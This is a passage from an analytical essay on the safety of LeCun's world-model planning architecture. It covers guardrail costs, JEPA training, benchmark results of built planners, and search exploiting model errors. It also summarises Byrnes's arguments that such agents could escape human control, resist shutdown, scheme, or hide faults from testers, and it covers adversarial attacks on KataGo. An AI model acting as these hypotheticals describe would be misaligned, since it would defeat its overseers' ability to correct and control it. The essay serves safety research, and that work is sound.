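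LeCun's wording doesn't settle whether guardrails are penalties or constraints. In 2024 he described the planner as minimising the task and guardrail objectives together, which suggests penalties. *World Models* (2026), the slides for his April lecture at Brown University, describes an agent that finds actions to accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which is how mathematicians phrase a constraint, but the diagrams still show guardrail costs. The choice also affects the search method. A planner that follows the slope of the cost can't use a rule that forbids a region to steer away from it, because the cost jumps at the boundary instead of rising towards it, but a planner that samples plans at random can discard the forbidden ones.

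The example takes the probabilities as given, but in practice they would be hard to estimate. If the planner samples 300 futures for plan B, about 74 percent of the time none of them will include a contact, and B will look as safe as C. Establishing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of contact is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 samples without a contact. Even then, the bound would apply only to contacts predicted by the world model. Planning for the worst possible future would avoid the need for exact probabilities, but it would always select plan C, which takes nearly twice as long as B.

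### Joint-embedding prediction

Before any of this can work, the world model has to learn how actions change the world. One option is to train it to predict the next camera image. LeCun argues against this because a model that generates images has to predict every detail, and many details are unpredictable. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each image into a latent representation, the list of numbers by which a trained network encodes a state of the world, and the model predicts the representation of the next image. In its simplest form, training reduces

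‖Pred(Enc(o_t), a_t) − Enc(o_{t+1})‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted representation and the real one. If the encoder learns at the same time, it is free to leave out details that nobody could predict, such as noise in the camera.

This freedom lets the encoder give every image the same representation, in which case the prediction is always right and the training loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse. It would make a planner useless, because the current state, the goal and every state in between would have the same representation, and no plan would look better than any other.

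LeCun groups the remedies for collapse into two families, distillation and information maximisation. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's own. This works well in practice, though he wrote in his 2024 slides that "we don't completely understand why it works!" Information maximisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises representations for being too alike. VICReg, an early method of this type, keeps each number in the representation varying from image to image and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. A developer can also avoid collapse by taking a pretrained encoder and freezing its weights.

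*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler information-maximising method called SIGReg. It projects a batch of representations onto 1,024 random directions and measures how much the distribution of values along each direction differs from a standard bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the values match the bell curve along every possible direction, the representations as a whole have the corresponding many-dimensional distribution, so they cannot all sit at one point. The full training loss is the prediction error plus λ times the SIGReg term, and λ is the only setting that needs tuning. An earlier system, PLDM, needed seven terms with six adjustable weights.

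Preventing collapse guarantees that the representation preserves some differences between inputs, but it doesn't determine which ones. As with MuZero's hidden states, no number in the list has an assigned meaning. What the encoder keeps depends on what helped it predict the training recordings, so it may leave out something a guardrail needs, such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf, if that was rare in the recordings or hard to predict.

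### Hierarchical planning

A planner that works in steps of a fraction of a second cannot plan a journey. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the world model's errors build up because each prediction becomes the input to the next. To address this, LeCun proposes a stack of world models. The lower ones predict the near future in detail, while the higher ones predict further ahead using more abstract representations that leave out most of the detail.

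His standard example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, the cost is the distance to Paris. The planner searches over large steps, such as getting to the airport and catching a plane, and the world model at that level predicts the state after each step. The first predicted state, being at the airport, becomes the goal of the level below, whose cost is the distance to the airport. The plan at that level is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Being in the street could then become the goal of a lower level, and so on down to muscle movements. Each level has a different kind of uncertainty. At the top, the agent may not know which airline it will use, and lower down, it may not know how heavy the traffic will be.

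In LeCun's diagrams, guardrail costs apply at every level, as they would need to, because a plan that looks harmless in the abstract can include a dangerous taxi ride. Somebody therefore has to write each guardrail more than once, in terms that suit each level's representation. The search, not the person who writes the top-level cost, produces the subgoals while the system is running, as predicted states in a learned representation. A reviewer would have to interpret those states to know the lower levels' subgoals at a given moment.

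### Planners that researchers have built

Several groups have built the core of this design, a learned world model and a search that uses it, and tested it on robot tasks. Four systems give a fair picture of progress from 2024 to 2026, and all of them search with the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and keeps those with the lowest cost. It then draws new sequences that resemble the ones it kept, and repeats the process several times. LeWorldModel, for example, draws 300 sequences at a time, keeps the best 30, and runs 10 or 30 rounds depending on the task. Maes and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee finding the best plan.

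The earliest of the four is *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers froze DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta had trained on a huge collection of pictures, and used recordings of simulated tasks to train a world model to predict the encoder's output. They tested the system on four of these tasks, with 50 pairs of start and goal positions each, including Push-T, in which the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position. Replanning helped a good deal in some tasks. In a world of two rooms with a door between them, the agent succeeded 74 percent of the time when it carried out its whole first plan and 96 percent when it replanned along the way. The system succeeded 82 percent of the time with unfamiliar room layouts, but only 34 percent with unfamiliar block shapes.

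Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) moved from simulation to real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They started with a frozen video encoder and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They then ran it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC placed a cup correctly in 80 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent for Octo, a model that imitates recorded actions and does no search. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

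LeWorldModel, from Maes and colleagues, trains its own encoder from scratch and has 15 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) instead predicts the state after any number of actions directly from the current state, which is faster and lets fewer errors accumulate.

| System | Success rates | Reported planning time |
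|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | maze 98%, two rooms 96%, arm reaching 92%, Push-T 90% | 53 s per plan |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | reaching 100%; grasping a cup 65%, a box 25%; pick-and-place with a cup 80%, with a box 65% | 16 s per action |
| LeWorldModel | two rooms 87%, arm reaching 86%, Push-T 96%, moving a cube 74% | under 1 s per plan |
| Fast LeWorldModel | two rooms 98%, arm reaching 88%, Push-T 96%, moving a cube 80% | 16.1 s, against 33.7 s for LeWorldModel in the same test |

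These figures are comparable only within a single paper. Gao and Xu list DINO-WM at 74 percent on Push-T, well below the 90 percent that Zhou and colleagues reported. Gao and Xu follow the test protocol of Maes and colleagues, who normally ran DINO-WM without the readings of the agent's own position that it originally used, and this may explain part of the difference. The planning times for LeWorldModel differ even more, and neither paper explains why. Within their own test, Maes and colleagues found LeWorldModel up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. Assran and colleagues, also within one paper, compared V-JEPA 2-AC with a planner based on Cosmos, a model that generates video. The Cosmos planner took four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task.

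The tasks are short. For LeWorldModel, the goal in most tasks is a state that occurred 25 time steps later in the same recording, so it is always close and reachable. V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead in the test that took 16 seconds per action. For pick-and-place, people had to give it two intermediate pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the system switched from one picture to the next at fixed times. In LeCun's proposal, the higher levels of the hierarchy would supply these intermediate goals. Maes and colleagues also list hierarchical planning as future work.

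### What the built planners minimise

In all four systems, the user specifies the goal with a picture. The encoder turns the picture o_g into a representation, and the planner minimises the distance between that representation and the predicted final state:

C = ‖s_{T+1} − Enc(o_g)‖².

V-JEPA 2-AC adds up the absolute differences instead of the squared ones, and Fast LeWorldModel has an optional extra term, but the idea is the same. A reviewer can quickly find this formula in the code and read it. But it is not a written cost in the sense that LeCun's architecture requires, because it doesn't specify what makes an outcome good. That depends on the picture and the encoder. A picture of a box on a shelf also shows the lighting, the position of the arm and everything else in view. The encoder determines how much each of these counts, and nobody chose those weights.

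Suppose the user gives the warehouse robot a picture of the package at the packing station. Plans A, B and C all end in the state the picture shows, so they all have a cost of about zero. The formula includes neither the travel time nor the probability of touching a person. It cannot include any probability, because each of the four world models predicts a single future for each plan.

None of the four systems has a guardrail cost. The diagram of planning with DINO-WM in LeCun's 2026 slides also contains a single cost, the distance to the target state. Two features of the newer systems look somewhat like guardrails. Assran and colleagues limited V-JEPA 2-AC to actions that move the gripper no more than about 13 centimetres. This is a hard constraint written in code, but they imposed it because the training recordings contained few large movements and the predictions for them were less reliable.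 Gao and Xu's optional term penalises a plan when two ways of predicting its final state disagree, and it raised the average success rate from 90.5 to 92 percent. Both features steer the planner away from predictions that are likely to be wrong. Any guardrail would benefit from that, but neither feature would stop a plan that the model correctly predicts will hurt someone.

Some guardrails would be easy to add to V-JEPA 2-AC. Its actions are changes in the gripper's position and angle, so a programmer can work out where the gripper will be by adding these changes to its current position, without using the learned representation. A rule that keeps the gripper out of a marked area could be an ordinary line of code, and it would hold as long as the motors carried out the commands accurately. A rule about anything else in the scene, such as a hand on the table, would need a detector that reads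 the learned representation.

Maes and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well such detectors might work. They trained small networks, called probes, to recover physical quantities from the representations in the cube task. With LeWorldModel, the correlation between recovered and true values was 0.99 for the gripper's position but only 0.21 for its orientation, even with the more flexible type of probe. DINO-WM's much larger representation gave 0.92 for orientation. A designer who chose LeWorldModel for its speed could therefore write a guardrail about the gripper's position, but probably not about its orientation. These correlations were measured on ordinary recordings, whereas a guardrail has to remain accurate on the plans that a search selects.

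### The April 2026 version of the design

By 2026 LeCun was presenting the design as the basis for the products of his company, AMI Labs. In the Brown lecture he says that agents built on language models use a network to map the current state directly to an action, while AMI Labs' agents plan with a world model. He lists being "controllable and safe" among the properties the company is aiming for. The lecture's main planning diagram is the one from 2024, with a task cost on the final state and guardrail costs on the states before it.

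The argument for safety by design is valid given its assumptions. If the guardrails measure the right things, the world model predicts them correctly, and every action comes from the search, the system will avoid a forbidden outcome whenever it can find an alternative. No amount of fine-tuning gives a comparable reason for confidence. But the systems LeCun presents as results in the lecture, including DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel, are evidence only that a search through a learned model can complete short tasks. They had no guardrails, so their success rates are not evidence of whether guardrails would work.

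LeCun also recommends limiting reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. He would use it only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, and then only to correct the world model or the critic. This would prevent training from altering the written cost, but experience would keep changing the critic, which estimates all costs beyond the end of the plan. When a planner looks only one action ahead, as V-JEPA 2-AC did, nearly all costs fall beyond that point.

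## Checking whether the planner pursues the written cost

LeCun's planner passes the location check for its fixed cost, because the intrinsic cost and the guardrails are code in a known place that a reviewer can read. But this code only scores what the learned modules predict, so meaning, control and pressure also depend on those modules.

A single wrong prediction can make the planner choose the wrong plan. In the warehouse example with w = 1,000, plan A has a true contact probability of 0.05, so its cost should be 60, and the planner should choose plan B, which costs 17. If the world model instead predicts a probability of 0.005 for plan A, the cost is 10 + 1,000 × 0.005 = 15, and the planner selects plan A. The cost function hasn't changed, but the robot will touch someone on one trip in twenty. A hard limit of 0.01 on contact probability would not rule out plan A, because the predicted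 0.005 is within it. Setting w above 1,500 would make the planner choose plan B, but a designer who didn't know about the error would have no reason to do this.

### A fixed cost and a changing representation

LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", but in his design the cost takes its input from the perception module and the world model, which keep learning.

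The usual training loss doesn't keep an encoder's output stable. If the output changes from Enc(o) to R·Enc(o), where R is any rotation of the latent space, and the predictor changes to match, every squared prediction error stays the same, because rotation preserves distances. The SIGReg term in LeWorldModel doesn't prevent this, since its target distribution is a bell curve with the same shape in every direction. So if a guardrail reads the 17th number in the encoder's output as the distance to the nearest person, further training can make that number measure something else without anyone editing the guardrail.

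In the discussion of his critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) asked how an immutable cost could work if its inputs keep changing. Roman Leventov, who has proposed changes to LeCun's design, answered that the world model could learn slowly enough for people and interpretation tools to keep up, perhaps changing only between versions. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC do something similar by freezing their encoders. Freezing the encoder seems right for a system with guardrails, but the robot then can't learn to represent anything new until the next release, when someone has to test every guardrail again.

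A stable representation may still lack information a guardrail needs. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied one example, overheating, in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2026). In one task, a robot arm had to keep a pot of wax from getting too hot, which an ordinary camera can't directly show. Controllers that had learned only from camera images could end up avoiding the sight of a failure instead of preventing it. To fix this, the researchers used additional sensors during training so that the representation had to include temperature.

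### The critic, the configurator and the fast policy

The critic estimates the costs beyond the end of the plan from those recorded in memory, so it can underestimate costs the system has never incurred. Byrnes (2026), in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, notes that in most systems of this kind, a part of the reward that has never been triggered has no influence on what the system currently aims for. If the warehouse robot has never touched anyone, its memory contains no contact costs for the critic to learn from. The critic may then predict no contact cost after a plan that ends with the robot at full speed, one metre from a crowded aisle. Adding simulated contacts to the memory or planning further ahead would help.

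The critic's judgement can also contradict the written cost. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a strong reward in the brain, but they have learned that it would be bad for them, and they act on that judgement. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the reward. That is good for them, but an artificial agent that did the same would have edited the reward function its engineer wrote. LeCun's planner is less exposed to this problem than most reinforcement learning systems because the written cost still scores every state up to the end of the plan.

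Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, considers the configurator especially critical because it adjusts the cost and is therefore the only way for people to change the agent's motivations. LeCun speculates that it might set only the relative weights of a few built-in drives, to keep the agent predictable. But changing a weight can be enough to undo a guardrail. If the configurator lowers w from 1,000 to 100, the planner selects plan A even when all the predictions are right. LeCun doesn't specify how the configurator would learn. If it learned from success at tasks, it would probably learn to reduce any weight that slowed the robot down. A designer can easily prevent this by writing a minimum for each guardrail weight into the code, or by giving the configurator no access to the guardrails.

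Planning is slow, so LeCun also proposes training a policy to imitate the planner's choices and using it for routine actions. Like the chess network that copies Stockfish's moves, this policy contains no cost. Suppose the designer finds that w = 100 was too low and raises it to 1,000. The planner switches to plan B immediately, but the policy keeps taking plan A until someone retrains it. It is safer to let the policy suggest plans and have the planner score them before the robot moves. The policy would still influence which plans are scored, as in MuZero.

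All of this assumes that each module performs only its assigned role. Vendrov warns that if developers train the system end to end, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own. One failure could occur if the training signal from the cost reaches the world model, which can then lower the predicted cost by predicting better outcomes, whether or not they happen. Developers should therefore train the world model on prediction error alone.

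### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes works on the safety of brain-like AI designs such as LeCun's. In a 2023 critique, he asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper describes its contents in a few phrases, and Byrnes argues that an agent whose intrinsic cost matched that description would probably try to escape human control.

He starts with three of the drives LeCun mentions: hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that incurs a cost when its battery is low has a reason to make sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it. An agent that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might cause it, and a curious one has a reason to seek new experiences without asking permission. Alignment researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's goal is, it usually helps to stay in operation, acquire resources and stop others from changing the goal.

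Byrnes argues that two easy fixes, deleting the three drives and treating the agent well, would not be enough. Curiosity, one of the drives, may be essential for learning, and even without the drives, a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell would create the same incentives. Most people who are treated well are kind in return because they also have a drive towards kindness, and somebody would have to build that drive into the agent.

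LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost should give low energy when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do this, and tries to turn the suggestion into a procedure. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a human is praising the robot or is in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The designer then freezes the network and uses it in the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip so that they thank it constantly, which would score close to perfect on these ratings.

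The last part of the argument is that the frozen network and the critic will both make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. The network has to score situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any in its memory. The planner's search will favour any mistakes that lower the predicted cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that edits films of happy people and discovers that certain strange textures produce extremely high scores. The critic's errors could matter more, because the agent would mistake a plan that exploits one for a brilliant new idea.

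One commenter objected that the cost would take latent representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the score network's errors less severe, but thought it could make rating harder, because a representation may partly encode how the agent is thinking about a scene. If the agent sees someone who is physically comfortable but distressed, the right rating depends on which fact the agent is attending to, and a human rater would have trouble determining that.

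These arguments apply at different levels of capability. An agent can act on a reason to avoid shutdown only if it can predict a shutdown and do something about it, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans a single arm movement at a time, can do neither. The lack of code for kindness matters for an agent with broad responsibilities but hardly at all for a warehouse robot, which only needs to avoid touching people. The argument about errors requires only a learned score and a search, so researchers have been able to test it on small systems.

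Byrnes has since argued that choosing rewards should be its own research field. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically spend a few paragraphs on what to reward and the rest on how to maximise it. He gives the example of a penalty for lying, which in practice penalises getting caught, because the code can respond only to lies that something detects. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that rewards that depend only on visible actions and the state of the world, which he calls "behaviorist", will eventually produce AI that pretends to cooperate. He thinks human social drives avoid this partly by responding to a person's thoughts, as when people feel some pride from merely imagining a friend's approval.

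LeCun's design could partly accommodate this idea, because its cost is computed from the agent's own predictions and could in principle penalise a plan that includes a lie before the agent tells it. The design could also use another of Byrnes's suggestions, scoring plans partly on whether "the humans will remain in control". Byrnes points out that a score for the final state can't express this, because an agent could take control and hand it back at the end. LeCun's guardrails apply to every predicted state, so they could express it. In both cases, though, the designer would need a detector that recognises deception or loss of control in a latent representation and stays reliable as the planner searches for low-cost plans.

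### Replies from Leventov, Vendrov and LeCun

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes an extra module, the Altruism Controller. It would record how much the prosocial and the self-interested terms usually contribute to a plan's cost in each context and at each level of planning. For example, saving power might normally dominate the cost of a single-step plan, while people's happiness dominates the cost of a plan for a day. If self-interested terms contributed unusually much to a plan's cost, the controller would make the agent reconsider the plan. Leventov also suggests adding components to the critic that check whether the ethics, science and reasoning behind plans are sound. He doesn't claim that any of this is guaranteed to work, and says the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it.

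Byrnes answered that he had no idea what code to write for the critic components, even if only one person's opinions mattered. This seems fair. The controller is more promising, because a system with separate cost terms can easily log each term's contribution. But the log would contain predicted costs, so in the warehouse example it would record a contact cost of 5 for plan A when the true figure is 50.

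Vendrov argues that LeCun's architecture would make AI much easier to interpret. The agent chooses a plan because it predicts that the plan will lead to a particular low-cost state, so its actions have a clear explanation. If people learn to read the world model's hidden states, they can see what the agent plans to do and reject any plan that contains a catastrophe before the agent acts on it. Commenting on Vendrov's post, Byrnes said he thought interpretation would be extraordinarily hard, though even harder with other designs. Vendrov doesn't expect the architecture to be safe without a great deal of testing. He compares it to self-driving cars, where engineers understand each component but still have to invest heavily in testing how the components interact.

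LeCun takes a similar view. He has compared AI safety to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did by building them, testing them and fixing the faults. A commenter on Vendrov's post, who had read part of LeCun's 2019 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought LeCun had in mind safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly. Byrnes replies to such arguments in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. An agent capable enough to plan around obstacles might treat testing and correction as obstacles too, and hide its faults until nobody could fix them. This is a serious objection to relying on iteration for very capable agents. For today's planners, LeCun's approach seems sensible, and the useful question is what faults engineers find when they test them.

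### Why a search selects errors

A search can exploit a model's errors even when they are unbiased. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans that all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest estimate averages 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5. If there is also a plan whose cost the model correctly estimates as 5, the planner will almost always choose one of the plans that cost 10 instead.

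| Plans with a true cost of 10 | Average lowest estimate | Chance that one of them beats the plan that costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.8% |

A more thorough search therefore makes the outcome worse here, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. Averaging two models with independent errors would reduce the 99.8 percent to about 18 percent, but two models trained on the same recordings will share many of their errors. Unlike in the example, similar plans also tend to have similar errors in practice. This leaves fewer independent chances for a mistake, but it also lets a method that keeps refining its best plans move further into a region where the model is wrong.

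### Exploitation in practice

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber documented an early case in *World Models* (2018). They trained a network to simulate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, then trained a policy entirely inside the simulation. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, where a player moving at random averaged 210. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulation more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. A policy trained with a suitable amount of randomness averaged 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

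In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that search a learned model, rather than a policy trained in one. Their tests included the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel. They ran the cross-entropy method as usual, but after each round of the search they carried out the best plan so far in the real simulator. On 148 problems from DINO-WM's two-room task, the predicted cost kept falling as the search continued, but the plan reached the goal less often: 56 percent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 percent after the usual 30, and 28 percent after 60.

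They then counted the problems for which a planner found a working plan during its search but ended with a final plan that failed. The counts here cover six of the thirteen combinations they tested. JEPA-WM is another released world model, and MPPI is a planner that averages its sampled plans, giving more weight to those with lower cost.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some point | Failed by the final plan |
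|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, two rooms | cross-entropy | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWorldModel, arm reaching | cross-entropy | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| JEPA-WM, two rooms | MPPI | 110 | 35 (32%) |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | cross-entropy | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | cross-entropy | 178 | 15 (8%) |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | cross-entropy | 46 | 0 |

Seven of the thirteen lost at least 14 percent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 percent, so exploitation is common but not inevitable. Published success rates tend to hide it because the tests usually let the agent replan after it has started to move. Replanning can help a robot that has gone to the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo a collision with a person.

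Restricting the planner to actions within the range of its training data cut the share of lost problems in the two-room task from 52 to 37 percent. It didn't change the share in the cube task, where the planner had found familiar actions that the model mispredicted in combination. Tian and colleagues also tested whether the predictions themselves could be used to identify failed plans. The predicted cost barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, and the best measure of whether a predicted state looked unfamiliar did only slightly better. In the two-room task, all but one of the failed plans ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be.

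This is a problem for Vendrov's proposal to read a plan and reject it if it contains a catastrophe. Someone who could read DINO-WM's representations perfectly would have seen a plan in which the agent reaches its goal. Reading a plan shows what the agent expects to happen, which helps if the concern is a harmful intention, but a plan that exploits the model's errors will look fine.

Tian and colleagues found a repair that works fairly well. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It can't recover the individual actions, because many sequences lead from one state to the other. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that sum. This raised success in DINO-WM's two-room task from 39 to 76 percent and added at most 3.1 percent to planning time in the systems they tested. Wrong position labels in the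 released training data had caused part of the original problem, and a model fine-tuned with corrected labels reached 82 percent. Planning had in effect exposed an error in the dataset, which is probably reason enough for anyone building such a system to run this kind of test.

### Attacks on KataGo

An exact world model doesn't remove the problem if the evaluation is learned. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, searches with the written rules of the game and has an explicit goal, but a neural network estimates who is winning. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo. The opponent loses to amateurs in ordinary Go, but it won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

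The attack works mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved. Human players have learned to do the same without a computer's help. More search made KataGo only slightly harder to beat. It still lost 72 percent of games when it examined 10 million positions per move, far more than in normal play.

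Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, a version trained over several rounds against new attackers, and a program with a different type of network. Each defence helped against existing attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three programs in 78 to 91 percent of games, mostly with variations on the same attack.

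A hostile opponent found the errors in these games, whereas the planner's own search did in Tian and colleagues' experiments. A warehouse robot has no opponent that trains against it for millions of games, but Go is an unusually favourable case for the defence, with exact rules, unlimited practice games and a program far stronger than any human. KataGo passes the location check, and its moves do come from a search for a win. It fails against hostile opponents because the learned part of its objective sometimes stops matching what it is supposed to measure.

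### Guardrails for learned world models

Since 2025, robotics researchers have been building the component that the planners in LeCun's lectures lack, a check on safety that works with a learned world model. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a latent safety filter. A classifier ℓ(z) learns to give a negative number to latent states z that show a failure, such as a bag spilling its contents. The filter then learns a value

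V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(f(z, a))},

where f is the world model. V(z) is negative if the state is already a failure or if every available action leads to one. Another system can control the robot as it likes until V gets too low, when the filter takes over with the safest action it can find. This looks further ahead than a guardrail cost on the states of a short plan, which can notice the spill only once it is within the planning horizon.

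The filter is learned, so it can be confidently wrong about situations missing from its training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) addressed this in *Uncertainty-Aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained several predictors, measured how much these disagreed, and made the filter treat strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. This precaution is sensible, but it can't catch an error that all the predictors share. Tian and colleagues also had difficulty spotting bad plans from the model's predictions, which is another reason for caution.

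*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of guardrails in a joint-embedding planner. The researchers used a frozen LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles. The vehicles had to avoid collisions, stay inside the workspace and, in the case of a tractor with a trailer, avoid jackknifing. One of the planners they compared was essentially LeCun's proposal. A small network predicted the clearance to the nearest obstacle from the latent representation, and the planner added a large penalty when the prediction was negative.

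JEPA-Shield instead translates the predicted representations back into physical positions and adds a margin for error. To set the margin, Kim and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 recordings it had not trained on, noted the largest scaled error in each, and took the 951st smallest of these numbers. If a new plan comes from the same process as the recordings, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all its errors will be within the margin. The shield requires every position within the margin to be safe. It checks a plan step by step and keeps only the part from which the vehicle could still stop safely.

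| Planner | Successful parking: car, trailer, photorealistic car | Unsafe episodes: car, trailer, photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|
| Learned clearance with a penalty | 29.2%, 35.4%, 57.3% | 36.5%, 41.7%, 12.5% |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4%, 82.3%, 99.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Each percentage comes from 96 episodes. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the shield, because JEPA-Shield also plans towards a physical position and predicts motion better. But removing only the error margin brought back some unsafe episodes in the first two settings, and removing the whole shield made 34.4 percent of the trailer episodes unsafe. In these tests, a readable constraint on physical quantities did much better than a penalty on a learned safety score, which was inadequate.

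*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that guardrails based on a world model's predictions gave language-model agents useful protection in some environments. But relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety, and it could make the agents complete fewer tasks.

JEPA-Shield had no unsafe episodes in 288, but the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean ten incidents a day for a fleet making 1,000 trips a day. Its 95 percent guarantee also depends on a margin that Kim and colleagues set using recorded actions from experts and existing controllers, whereas the planner chooses its plan from between about 1,000 and 4,000 candidates. The model is more likely to be wrong about a plan selected this way than about a typical recording. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover all the candidates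 at once, and that it applies to the chosen plan only if that plan meets the same statistical assumption as the recordings. Measuring the errors on plans the planner had selected would be a better test, although changing the margin would then change which plans it selects.

The guarantee also doesn't cover errors in detecting obstacles, and the shield assumes that obstacles stay still. This is reasonable for parked cars, but the warehouse robot's guardrail is about people, who may move while the plan runs.

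## Building a system around a formal specification and a verifier

JEPA-Shield takes its error margin from recordings, so its guarantee covers only plans that resemble them. Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of designs, aims for a guarantee that covers everything an explicit model of the world allows for. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the family and compared its purpose to the history of bridge building. About 25 percent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As engineers came to understand the theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

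Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide similar evidence. Testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### World model, specification and verifier

In a guaranteed-safe design, developers combine the AI with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier uses the world model to check that the AI meets the specification.

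The policy π maps everything the AI has observed and done so far to probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification φ assigns a number φ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes this number or finds a range that contains it. The system has a guarantee if the verifier's result falls within limits people set in advance.

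For the warehouse robot, φ(π, m) could be the probability that the robot completes a trip without touching anyone. If the minimum is 0.999 and the verifier shows that the probability is at least 0.9995, the robot passes.

The model returns a set of distributions because nobody has good probabilities for some events, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. A designer may know that a person near the aisle can walk in any direction at up to two metres per second, but not how likely each direction is. The model can include all of these movements, and the verifier has to show that the robot is safe for every one.

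A system can satisfy a specification completely, unlike a cost function. Dalrymple and colleagues require this property to reduce optimisation pressure. A planner always gains from lowering its predicted cost, but a robot that has met the limit of 0.999 gains nothing from appearing safer. Some pressure remains because an AI searching for the fastest policy that passes will tend to favour policies whose risk the model underestimates.

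The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 90 percent.

The AI can remain a black box. As long as the verifier shows that the AI's policy meets the specification, the guarantee holds regardless of how developers trained the AI or what it is aiming at. This is a big practical advantage, but it gives the specification a different role from LeCun's written cost. His planner is built to minimise the cost, whereas the AI here may be pursuing another objective within the limits of the specification.

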